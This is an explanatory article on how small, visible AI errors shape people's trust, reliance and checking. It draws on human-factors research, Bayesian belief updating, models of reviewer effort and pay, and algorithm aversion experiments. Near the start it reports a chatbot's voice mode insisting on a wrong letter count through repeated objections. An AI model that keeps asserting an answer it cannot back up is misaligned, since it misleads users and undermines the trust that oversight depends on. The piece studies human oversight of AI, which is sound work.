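# How small visible errors change people's trust in AI and their oversight of it

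## What trust, reliance and vigilance mean

Some mistakes made by artificial intelligence (AI) systems are plain enough for anyone to notice. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, studied how people respond to such mistakes in autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers long before they studied chatbots. These responses matter for oversight, the job of watching an AI system and stepping in when it goes wrong, because overseers learn about a system partly from the mistakes they happen to see.

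In September 2026, the voice mode of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, made a very small mistake. A content creator who goes by Husk asked it how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen", and it answered three. The word has four. The chatbot kept its answer through several rounds of objection, even after it had spelled the word out, as Landymore reported in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (2026). A year earlier, the blogger minimaxir (2025) repeatedly asked several language models to count the b's in "blueberry", and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat was often wrong.

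Someone who sees this can stop using the chatbot, keep using it but check its answers more, or laugh and carry on as before. Any of these could be sensible, depending on what the miscount reveals about the answers the person will want later, which can be hard to know. Husk's chatbot had named GPT-6 as its underlying model. An OpenAI employee then explained that voice mode ran on an older model, which can pass questions to a stronger one but had not done so in this case. A viewer who concluded that GPT-6 cannot count letters would have judged the wrong model.

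### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Trust is a person's belief or feeling that a system will perform well, and researchers measure it with ratings. Reliance means acting on the system's output, and researchers measure it by what people choose. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that AI research still draws on, distinguishes the two because factors other than trust also affect reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off for lack of time, or because switching it on is more trouble than it is worth. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. So a survey that finds lower trust after an error does not show whether anyone behaved differently.

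Verification is checking an output against other evidence before acting on it. Vigilance is sustained attention to the possibility of error, and it shows in how much a person checks and how many errors they catch. These two measures can differ, since a person may check an output and still miss the mistake. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. Nearly all the experiments measured reliance, and few directly measured whether people became sceptical or checked anything. This is a weakness in the evidence because, when reliance drops, it is often unclear whether users found a fault or just began ignoring the advice.

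Whether a drop in reliance does any good depends on the output the user turns down:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Good output used | Underreliance: good output wasted |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance: error gets through | Error stopped |

Suppose a system is right 95 times in 100, and a user has accepted all its answers. After seeing a mistake, the user starts rejecting one answer in five, more or less at random. Out of 100 answers, the user now rejects about one wrong answer and 19 correct ones. Rejecting only the five wrong answers would have stopped every error without losing any correct answers. A trust rating could fall by the same amount in both cases.

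Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse." Misuse leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. In Lee and See's example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In their example of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefit of having them.

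Parasuraman and Riley also identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm's trigger without considering how rare the danger is. If fires are very rare, even a good smoke detector will ring mostly for burnt toast, and people will learn to ignore it or pull out the battery. The miscounted e's are a similar kind of error. Both are minor and obvious, but either may lead someone to stop using a system that would later have been useful.

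Calibration is the match between how far a person relies on a system and how reliable it is on the task at hand. Lee and See, who framed calibration in terms of trust, added two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability barely changes the person's trust. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment, or to the system as a whole. After the "seventeen" exchange, a user with highly specific trust would doubt voice mode's letter counting and little else, while a user with unspecific trust would have less trust in everything the chatbot does.

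### Being warier and being more discerning

People can be well calibrated on average and still reject the wrong outputs. Someone who accepts 90% of the output of a system that is 90% right looks well calibrated, but if they reject at random, they will throw out nine good answers for every bad one. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates how much people reject from how well they choose what to reject. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people looking for inaccurate and unfair outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise treats monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong.

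For a person reviewing AI output, the "signal" is a wrong output and the response is to reject it. Rejecting a wrong output is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Rejecting a right output is a false alarm. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones. The response threshold is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before rejecting. With H for the share of wrong outputs rejected and F for the share of right outputs rejected, the usual measures are

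d′ = z(H) − z(F) for sensitivity, and

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] for the threshold,

where z converts a proportion into a distance along the bell curve. A lower c means a reviewer who is readier to reject.

Suppose a reviewer gets 100 outputs, 10 of them wrong. The reviewer then sees the system make a silly mistake, and one of two things happens.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected (of 10) | Right outputs rejected (of 90) | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c |
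|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | 6 | 9 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Afterwards, only warier | 8 | 22 | 1.53 | −0.07 |
| Afterwards, more discerning | 8 | 9 | 2.12 | 0.22 |

The warier reviewer and the more discerning one both catch two more errors, but the warier one also throws away 13 more good outputs and is no better than before at telling good from bad. Counting only the errors caught would make the two look equally improved.

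That price can be worth paying. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard rule for the best threshold. Reject an output when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, with

β* = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss),

where each cost includes the benefit forgone. In the example, the original threshold is about right if a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, and the warier one if it costs ten times as much. The formula also has an awkward implication for very reliable systems: the rarer the errors, the more evidence a reviewer should want before rejecting anything, unless the cost of a miss rises to match.

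In practice, people's thresholds can change without a change in their sensitivity. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations declared a theme present on less evidence. Knowing more about the task improved people's sensitivity but did not steady their threshold. Because the recommendations made people readier to say a theme was present, the study is not an example of errors making people wary, but it does show that measuring accuracy alone can miss a change in threshold.

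Bo and colleagues (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 participants answer logic and estimation questions alone and then again with advice from a language model. The advice came with a disclaimer, with its uncertain parts highlighted, or with the answer left implicit. These changes reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, roughly as one would expect if people had become warier of good and bad advice alike.

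The harm done by indiscriminate wariness also depends on whether the person or the machine is better at the task. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), treating advice even-handedly works best when the two are about equally accurate. When the machine is more accurate, leaning towards its advice helps, so the same amount of wariness does more harm as systems improve.

### The errors people see and the errors that matter

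A visible error is one the user can recognise without special effort, like the missing e. A silent error looks like correct work, so users can find it only by checking. Blanchard and colleagues note that correct and hallucinated answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent, so the text may give no sign of an error. They cite Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer misleading information while the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

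An error's stakes are the harm that acting on it could cause, and they have no fixed connection to how easy the error is to spot. A drug dose in kilograms is high-stakes but visible, while a slightly wrong date in a pub quiz is silent but low-stakes. Overseers worry about errors that are both silent and high-stakes, such as the invented citations for which courts in several countries have sanctioned lawyers. The main question is whether seeing obvious, low-stakes errors makes people better at catching silent, high-stakes ones.

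One hypothesis is that seeing small errors keeps people alert to serious ones. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* describes "vigilance atrophy" in overseers who get too little stimulus. Experiments on automation complacency, the habit of checking a system too little because it has usually worked, start from a similar concern. An occasional miscounted letter would then remind people to check a legal citation too. If that is right, a developer who removes the silly errors but leaves the rare serious ones could make oversight worse.

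The rival hypothesis is that visible errors make some people stop using AI and mislead those who continue. The best-known form of the first effect is algorithm aversion, in which people choose a human judge over an algorithm that performs better. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) predicted in advance that errors on easy tasks would reduce use more than errors on hard ones, because easy-task errors are more surprising and leave people less sure what the tool can do. In the second effect, someone who has seen a chatbot fail at spelling may conclude that spelling is its weakness and trust a polished paragraph about law more than they should.

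People may also keep trusting an assistant that makes errors. In two experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got no feedback were less easily persuaded by an assistant's false claims than by another assistant's true ones. Yet by the final trial, they were as likely to trust the misleading assistant as others were to trust the helpful one. The paper suggests that they were sure enough to keep their own view but not sure enough to dismiss the assistant. The result may not apply to obvious errors, such as miscounting the letters in a word, because these leave less room for doubt about who is wrong.

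The two hypotheses predict different numbers in the reviewer's table. If seeing errors makes people more attentive, they should reject more wrong outputs without rejecting many more right ones. If it causes disuse, they should reject more of both. A study can't distinguish between the hypotheses if it reports only trust ratings or only how often people accepted advice.

### How often AI still fails at easy things

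This matters because AI systems still make easy-task errors, meaning mistakes on things people find easy. In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published a test of 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. The questions are simple to explain, need no expertise, and make a leading model look absurd when it gets them wrong. One shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

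On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the team also asked how often a model would answer every variant in a group correctly on four tries each, 16 correct answers in all. By that standard, the same five models averaged 86%. Small error rates compound over repeated tries, so the top model fell from 97.8% to 92.4% and the fifth from 95.6% to 80.5%. The team kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so ordinary users should meet fewer such mistakes, though someone who asks a chatbot dozens of questions a day will probably still meet some.

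Users may not notice these errors, however. In 40% of the failed cases the answer was a near miss, off by one or wrong in a single element, and most wrong answers came with no expression of doubt. People typically needed about a minute per question and still got about 9% of them wrong. Users can see an error on an easy task only if they do the task themselves, so someone who asks a chatbot to count the mugs to avoid counting them will not see that five should have been four.

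The results also give some support to the worry about misplaced confidence. Across 19 categories of question, models tended to do better where people did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest categories for people and among the models' weakest. People who expect a model to fail at what they find difficult themselves are therefore likely to look for errors in the wrong places. Seeing a model fail one question is only a modest help, since a model that failed one question in a group was only slightly more likely than chance to fail the very similar questions in that group.

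## What theory predicts about errors and attention

A visible mistake can change how accurate a person thinks a system is and whether they think its work is worth checking. Probability theory gives a benchmark for how much the belief about accuracy should change. Economists have modeled the decision to check by assuming that attention takes effort and that people use it only where the benefit outweighs the effort.

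### How far one error should move a belief

Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is right 95% of the time, and holds this belief about as firmly as if they had seen 20 answers, 19 of them correct. The chatbot then makes a mistake. In effect the user has now seen 19 correct answers out of 21, so the belief should fall to about 90%, and no further. This is Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, give the general formula. If the starting belief is p₀ and is worth S past cases, then after c correct answers and f failures

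expected accuracy = (S × p₀ + c) ÷ (S + c + f).

How far trust should fall after one error depends on S, the number of cases the prior belief is worth. One failure should lower the 95% estimate only to 94.5% if it is worth 200 cases, but to 63% if it is a hunch worth two. So a steep fall in trust after one error may be reasonable in someone who had little to go on, and researchers can't call it an overreaction without knowing how firm the belief was beforehand. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, estimated this by asking people in advance what they would believe if the next answer were right and if it were wrong. Under the formula, the gap between the two replies is 1 ÷ (S + 1), so a gap of about five percentage points means the belief is worth about 20 cases.

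When people think a system is good, a failure should also change their beliefs much more than a success does. A correct answer would have raised the first user's 95% to only 95.2%. After the mistake, it takes 19 correct answers in a row to get back to 95%.

A user who walks away after the mistake will never see those 19 answers. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, cite a theoretical result by de Véricourt and Gurkan on this problem. Decision-makers often find out whether the AI was right only when they follow its advice, so someone who keeps overriding it may never get enough evidence to tell whether it is better than they are. Their distrust can then last even if each step in their reasoning was sound.

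Biswas and colleagues compared people with the benchmark. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. After each of the 7,200 trials, participants saw whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right next time. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula prescribes.

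That average combines two different groups of reports. In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues found that 67.3% of reports did not change after feedback, while the estimated response among the rest was about 95% of the Bayesian one. Selecting only the reports that changed makes the response look larger, so the 95% figure doesn't show that people update almost perfectly whenever they update. Participants who left a report unchanged may also have made a small update that they didn't bother to enter. Still, "people move half as far as they should" seems a poor description of most individual trials.

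Either way, this is underreaction, whereas algorithm aversion would suggest a collapse in trust. The experiment's design may explain some of the difference. Participants saw on every trial whether the AI's answer was right, even if they had not used it, so those who avoided the AI still saw its successes.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. A participant whose belief was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider any carry-over irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the same assistant did all three tasks and a user might reasonably think that a system that is bad at grammar is a bit more likely to be bad at planning trips. How much should carry over depends on what the user believes about the pattern of the system's errors.

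### When an easy-task error should raise trust

The formula above uses a single accuracy for everything a system does. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) instead starts from the fact that a model can be excellent on one question and confidently wrong on a similar one. He compares it to a bridge whose supports are alternately two and eight metres apart, so that the average span is five metres. Someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long, weak spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres over the walk. Doubling the number of supports makes every span safer but leaves the bridge just as uneven. On this view, users need to know which kinds of questions the model is weak on, and one failure is evidence mainly about similar questions.

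People who see an error have to judge which other tasks it is evidence about. When a person fails an easy task, we expect them to fail harder ones too. A pupil who gets 7 + 5 wrong, for example, will probably not manage algebra. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) formalises this reasoning as the "Ability Model," in which each agent has one level of ability, each task has one level of difficulty, and failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. The reasoning is sound for an AI as long as the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the AI. If they aren't, failing an easy task can be evidence that the AI will do well on hard ones.

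Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that an AI errs as people do, getting 99% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones right. The user gives the other 20% to the possibility that it is equally good at both, with 90% accuracy. Expected accuracy on hard tasks is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 90% = 74%. Now the AI fails an easy task. The human-like AI would do this 1% of the time and the even one 10% of the time, so the chance that the AI is human-like becomes

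(0.8 × 0.01) ÷ (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10) = 0.29.

The AI is now probably the even kind, so its expected accuracy on hard tasks rises to 0.29 × 70% + 0.71 × 90%, or about 84%. Its expected accuracy on easy tasks falls from 97% to 93%.

Compare a user who believes in the Ability Model. This user gives 80% to a strong AI (99% on easy tasks, 80% on hard ones) and 20% to a weak one (90% and 50%). Both users start with the same expectations, and they see the same mistake:

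| | Easy tasks, before | Easy tasks, after | Hard tasks, before | Hard tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI may err unlike people | 97% | 93% | 74% | 84% |
| AI is either strong or weak | 97% | 93% | 74% | 59% |

Both users updated correctly given what they believed. Their trust in the AI with hard work now differs by 25 points, and the mistake itself can't show which of them is right.

The evidence on current systems somewhat favours the first user's picture. Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 414 school maths problems in 2023, and how hard people found a problem did not predict whether the model would fail it. In Kelly and colleagues' much newer test, models tended to do better where people did worse, which favours that picture more strongly.

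But even a small suspicion that the AI is simply bad is enough to cancel this rise in trust. If the first user sees a 5% chance that the AI is bad (80% accurate on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones), and that 5% comes out of the chance that it is human-like, the same easy mistake leaves expected accuracy on hard tasks unchanged at about 73%. The suspicion may be close to zero for a leading model with a long public record, but it probably shouldn't be for an unfamiliar vendor's chatbot.

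Dreyfuss and Raux also model people who keep judging AI by how hard tasks are for humans, even after seeing many results. In the model, these people end up using AI for everything or for nothing, even when it would be most profitable to use it only for the tasks it does better. When they see the AI beat people at one kind of task, they conclude that it has more ability in general and hand it the other kind as well.

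### Why a better AI can lead to worse decisions

The theory so far covers only how the user forms a belief. Whether they then check anything depends on how much time and effort checking takes. Dell'Acqua builds a small model of this decision in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which he then tested on professional recruiters.

A recruiter must decide whether a job candidate is good or bad. A machine gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1. Good candidates tend to get high scores and bad ones low scores, and a number a describes how precise the machine is. Formally, the score has density a·s^(a−1) for a good candidate and a·(1−s)^(a−1) for a bad one. At a = 1 the score is pure noise, and as a grows without limit it becomes perfect. If good and bad candidates are equally common, the recruiter who sees the score should believe the candidate is good with probability

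P = s^(a−1) ÷ [s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)].

The recruiter can now follow the machine or make an effort. In the model, a correct decision is worth 1. Effort always finds the truth but subtracts C, so it yields 1 − C for certain. Following the machine yields P if the recruiter hires and 1 − P if the recruiter rejects. Effort is therefore worthwhile only when P lies between C and 1 − C, where the machine leaves enough doubt. Outside that range, the recruiter follows the machine and is sometimes wrong.

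With C = 0.2, the recruiter makes an effort whenever P is between 20% and 80%. A more precise machine leaves fewer candidates in that range:

| Precision a | Machine alone is right | Scores that prompt effort | Share of candidates checked | Recruiter and machine together are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | all | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 0.06 to 0.94 | 90% | 98.6% |
| 2.5 | 82% | 0.28 to 0.72 | 39% | 95.7% |
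| 5 | 97% | 0.41 to 0.59 | 6% | 98.8% |

Between a = 1.5 and a = 2.5, the machine gets much better but the decisions get worse, because the recruiter now skips more than half of the candidates. The machine isn't yet good enough to make up for this, but it is by a = 5. This is Dell'Acqua's first theorem, that joint accuracy is U-shaped in the machine's precision. If the recruiter's effort doesn't always reveal the truth, he expects a J shape, with a smaller dip and a higher end point.

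The recruiter's own payoff in this model, which is joint accuracy minus the effort of checking, rises steadily from 0.81 to 0.88 to 0.98 over the last three rows, so the recruiter isn't being careless. The dip in joint accuracy hurts only those who care about the decisions and don't bear the effort, such as the employer or the candidates. The dip also depends heavily on the stakes. At C = 0.2, a wrong decision is only five times as bad for the recruiter as a check. At C = 0.02, it is fifty times as bad, and joint accuracy never drops below 99.7%. The model therefore predicts trouble mainly where overseers have little personal stake in being right.

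Dell'Acqua's recruiters know how precise their machine is. Someone who has to learn this from experience will respond to errors, and the Bayesian benchmark shows roughly how. Suppose a simpler user checks every answer when expected accuracy is below 1 − C, and none otherwise. The user initially expects 95% accuracy, with a confidence equivalent to having seen 20 cases, and C is 0.08, so the threshold for checking is 92%. One error lowers expected accuracy to 90%, and the user starts checking. Four correct answers bring it back to 92%, and the user stops checking after the fifth. If C is 0.2 instead, the user starts checking only after four errors in a row.

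Theory predicts that an occasional small error makes a rational user check more only if the user was already close to the point where checking is worth the effort, and that the effect wears off within a few good answers. Errors would have to keep coming for such a user to keep checking.

### When distrust helps and when it hurts

Dell'Acqua's second theorem is that algorithm aversion, which he models as believing a machine less precise than it is, improves joint decisions. A recruiter who underrates the machine checks some cases that a well-informed recruiter would accept without checking. In the model, checking always finds the truth, so the extra checks can only improve accuracy. In the example with C = 0.2, a recruiter who thinks a machine of precision 5 has a precision of 2.5 checks 19% of candidates instead of 6%, and joint accuracy rises from 98.8% to 99.8%.

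This result assumes that a person who tries will always be right, so it does not show that damaging trust through silly mistakes is generally useful. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the assumption rules out cases where the AI is more accurate than the person. Suppose instead that a recruiter who tries is right 90% of the time, knows this, and replaces the machine's judgement with their own. The machine's true precision is still 5, so it would be right 97% of the time by itself.

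| Precision the recruiter believes in (true value 5) | Joint accuracy if effort always finds the truth | Joint accuracy if effort is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| 2.5 | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| 1.5 | over 99.9% | 95.7% |
| 1 (useless) | 100% | 90% |

Mild distrust still helps, because it leads the recruiter to check candidates for whom the machine's confidence is below 90%. Stronger distrust leads them to check candidates for whom it is 97% or 99%, and a recruiter who is right 90% of the time lowers accuracy on those cases. At a believed precision of 1.5, the pair does worse than the machine alone. The theorem therefore fails for any system that is clearly better than its overseer on most cases, unless the overseer can tell the few doubtful cases from the rest. A recruiter who combined the machine's score with their own findings would lose less accuracy. Human accuracy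 is also not fixed, since a more reliable AI gives people fewer failures to learn from, as *The Institutional Window* (2026) argues.

Checking also takes time from other work. Qi and Wang model a worker who sets up a project, lets an AI attempt it, and then decides how long to spend reviewing and correcting the result. More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. Suppose setup takes one hour, an hour of review would catch and fix 63% of failures, and the AI succeeds alone on 26% of projects. A worker who knows this should spend about 41 minutes on each review, and 63% of the projects will succeed. A worker who thinks the AI is useless spends 69 minutes, which raises the success rate to 76% but produces about 4% fewer successful projects in the same number of hours.

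Overrating the AI is worse in this example. A worker who thinks its ability grows twice as fast with its size as it does expects it to succeed alone on 45% of projects, and so reviews each for only 11 minutes. The success rate drops to 38% and total output falls by 13%. Qi and Wang prove that part of this asymmetry holds generally. Improving an AI that people underrate still raises output, just more slowly, but if they overrate it enough, some improvements lower output, even below what the person would have managed alone. In their model, a small visible error could therefore do more good by correcting overconfidence than harm by making a cautious worker more cautious. Which effect it has depends on what the worker believed beforehand.

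### What it costs to pay for attention

An employer can try to pay people to check AI output more than they otherwise would. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, found that this gets harder as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. When errors are rare, almost every output a reviewer checks is correct, and the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, rational firms may respond by limiting their use of AI, accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

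*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. In its model, the AI is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which the employer cannot see. When the AI is wrong, effort gives the reviewer some chance of correcting it. The employer sees only whether the final output is correct, and pays on that basis.

The simplest case shows the problem. Let the chance of correcting an error equal e, let effort cost e²/2, and let the employer pay R for each correct output. The final output is correct with probability 1 − p(1 − e), so the reviewer's expected gain is

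R × [1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2.

Here R is the pay per correct output, p is the AI's error rate, and e is the reviewer's effort. More effort raises expected pay at the rate R × p and the cost of effort at the rate e, so the reviewer stops where the two rates are equal, at e = R × p. To get effort of 0.5, the employer must set R = 0.5/p, which is 5 per correct output when the AI is wrong one time in ten and 500 when it is wrong one time in a thousand.

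Almost all of this money pays for outputs the AI got right on its own. At p = 0.001, a reviewer who does nothing still collects the 500 on 999 outputs out of 1,000. Effort of 0.5 earns another 0.25 per output on average, the same as at p = 0.1, but the employer has to pay a hundred times as much to offer that reward.

Yin and colleagues prove that any pay rule that is linear in accuracy has this flaw. To sustain a given level of effort from a risk-neutral reviewer, expected pay must be at least a constant divided by p. They also show that under more elaborate rules, such as spot checks or bonuses for high average accuracy, the minimum still grows without limit as p falls, though perhaps only in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p. At that rate, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.001 would triple the minimum for a risk-neutral reviewer, whereas under a linear rule it would rise a hundredfold.

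How far this applies to real workplaces depends on two assumptions, the first being that pay can't go below zero. If the employer could instead pay a fixed wage and fine the reviewer 500 for every wrong output, the incentive would be the same, and at an effort of 0.5 the fines would average only 0.25 per output. Dismissal, lawsuits and the court sanctions on lawyers who filed invented citations work a bit like such fines. But rarer errors need larger fines, and a penalty can't take more than a person has to lose.

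The other assumption, made in the proof for elaborate rules, is that a single pay rule must work at every error rate. An employer who knows p can choose a rule that suits it. At p = 0.001, a bonus of about 824 for a flawless batch of 1,000 outputs would also induce effort of 0.5, at an average cost of about 0.5 per output, far below 500. But the employer would have to find out whether all 1,000 outputs were correct, which is the job it hired the reviewer to do, and a reviewer who worked as hard as agreed would still lose the bonus about 39% of the time. So the theorem is better read as a warning about paying for accuracy one output at a time, or under a fixed scheme while the AI keeps improving, than as proof that nobody can afford vigilance. Yin and colleagues' solution is to pay a bonus for catching deliberately planted errors.

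A related model by Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, needs no change in the AI's error rate. They assume that AI makes passable work much easier and careful work only a little easier. A worker who coasts gets a good result with probability q anyway, so to make care worthwhile the firm must pay at least

(cost of careful work − cost of passable work) ÷ (1 − q)

for a good result. If q is 0.75 and AI widens the cost gap from 0.4 to 0.7, the required pay rises from 1.6 to 2.8, even though both kinds of work have become easier. Firms may then stop paying for care altogether, even when careful work would create more value in total.

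Stronger incentives can also make people rely too little on AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that bonuses that changed with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI. But people completed fewer tasks, and the bonuses could make them rely less on an AI that was clearly better. This is the same problem as in Dell'Acqua's second theorem, since paying people to think for themselves helps only where their thinking improves on the machine's.

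Bastani and Cachon also suggest using AI with predictable weaknesses. In the linear example, suppose a system with p = 0.001 made all its errors in a recognisable 1% of its outputs. The error rate there would be 10%, so the employer could pay 5 instead of 500 for the same effort on each of those outputs and leave the rest unchecked. Gans similarly concludes that a tool too risky to use blindly can be worth using if people can see where it is reliable.

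The p in these models covers errors that take effort to find. A reviewer can correct an obvious mistake without effort, so it adds nothing to the reward for searching. It can still change how hard the reviewer searches, because in practice effort (e) equals the pay per correct output (R) times the rate of hidden errors the reviewer expects. At a pay of 5, a reviewer who expects hidden errors in 2% of outputs makes an effort of 0.1. If a run of obvious mistakes raises that expectation to 4%, effort doubles, whether or not the true rate is any higher. If the reviewer attributes the mistakes to a quirk of spelling or counting, effort stays at 0.1. Removing obvious mistakes would therefore reduce attention only among reviewers who treat them as evidence of hidden errors.

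## Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

A fall in trust after an error can be reasonable or excessive, depending on what the person believed beforehand. To study this, researchers have to compare people who have seen a machine make mistakes with similar people who have not. The best-known experiments of this kind are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants chose whether to bet on forecasts from a simple statistical model or from a person.

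### Five studies of one bet

In Study 1, 361 people at a university laboratory played admissions officers for a business school. They read the files of real past students, with details such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and forecast each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same details. The researchers told participants that the model was sophisticated and that thoughtful analysts had built it.

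The researchers then split participants at random into four groups. The control group saw no forecasts. The "human" group made 15 forecasts and learned the true answer after each. The "model" group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true answers, and the "model-and-human" group made their own forecasts and also saw the model's. Everyone then had to make a single choice of whose forecasts would determine their bonus for ten new students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

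The other studies varied this design. Study 2 put all 206 participants in the model-and-human group and tested three ways of paying them. In Studies 3a and 3b, run online with 410 and 1,036 people, the task was to rank US states by number of departing airline passengers. Participants saw ten forecasts and then bet on one more. Study 4 repeated Study 1 with 354 people, except that the human forecaster was an earlier participant.

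In every study, the model's forecasts were more accurate than people's, which had 15–29% more error in the student task and 90–97% more in the airline task. Yet in all four studies that compared groups, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing the human forecaster perform did not make people significantly less likely to bet on the human.

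The next table compares people who saw both forecasters with people who never saw the model perform. The last two columns are calculated from the reported chi-squared statistics, which limit the possible drop in the share of people betting on the model. If between 30% and 70% of people bet on the model overall, the true drop is within about a tenth of the figure given.

| Study | Task | Saw the model beat the human | Largest possible drop, all who saw both | Largest possible drop, those who saw the model win |
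|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students | 61 of 90 | 41 points | 33 points |
| 3a | Airlines | 92 of 99 | 13 points | 10 points (not significant) |
| 3b | Airlines | 232 of 257 | 16 points | 12 points |
| 4 | Students | 60 of 89 | 24 points | 17 points |

The result is striking because, across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model beat the human. In Studies 1 and 4, only about two thirds did. The rest watched 15 rounds in which the human did at least as well, so they had some reason to be unimpressed by the model. Leaving out everyone who did not see the model win makes the effect smaller in every study, and in Study 3a it is no longer significant (p = 0.111).

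Study 3b repeated Study 3a with a larger sample. Dietvorst and colleagues say they ran it because similar studies before 3a had given weaker results. The effect appeared again, even among people who had seen the model outperform human forecasts (p = 0.002), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Still, the effect in the airline task is modest. The large effect people tend to remember comes from the student task, where the model was only slightly better than the participants.

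### What the errors taught people

After choosing whose forecasts to bet on, participants rated their confidence in the model and in the human on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Study | Forecaster rated | Control | Saw human | Saw model | Saw both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | 3.04 | 3.17 | 2.49 | 2.63 |
| 1 | Human | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.60 | 2.66 |
| 3a | Model | 3.40 | 3.57 | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| 3a | Human | 2.85 | 2.90 | 3.07 | 3.03 |
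| 3b | Model | 3.75 | 3.61 | 3.34 | 3.36 |
| 3b | Human | 2.92 | 2.78 | 2.83 | 2.90 |
| 4 | Model | 3.30 | 3.28 | 2.86 | 2.87 |
| 4 | Human | 3.11 | 2.79 | 3.01 | 2.97 |

In Study 1, confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group but 2.49 among participants who had watched the model perform, roughly level with their confidence in the human. In the airline studies, confidence in the model stayed higher than confidence in the human, by about half a point in Study 3b.

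The errors behind this fall were ordinary forecasting misses based on limited information, unlike a miscounted letter. In Study 1, the model was off by about 23 percentiles on average and participants by about 27. Someone who answered "50th percentile" for every student would have been off by about 25, if the students' ranks were evenly spread. Participants could recognise a miss only because the researchers showed them the true answer. No group watched a model that made no errors, so the studies measure the effect of seeing a realistic track record that includes both hits and misses.

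That track record should have lowered people's expectations. In Study 1, the control group expected the model to come within five percentiles 47% of the time, while people who had watched it expected 28%. Judging by the bonuses, the true figure was about 18%, so even those who had watched it were too optimistic.

The Bayesian formula gives a rough idea of whether participants overreacted. The model had about 2.7 hits in 15 forecasts, and participants' estimates of its accuracy fell from 47% to 28%, which fits a starting belief with the weight of about nine past cases. Their estimates of their own accuracy fell from 37% to 27% after they had watched themselves, which fits one with the weight of about 20. These figures are calculated from group averages, but the difference seems reasonable, because participants had years to form a view of their own judgement and knew the model only from a short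 description.

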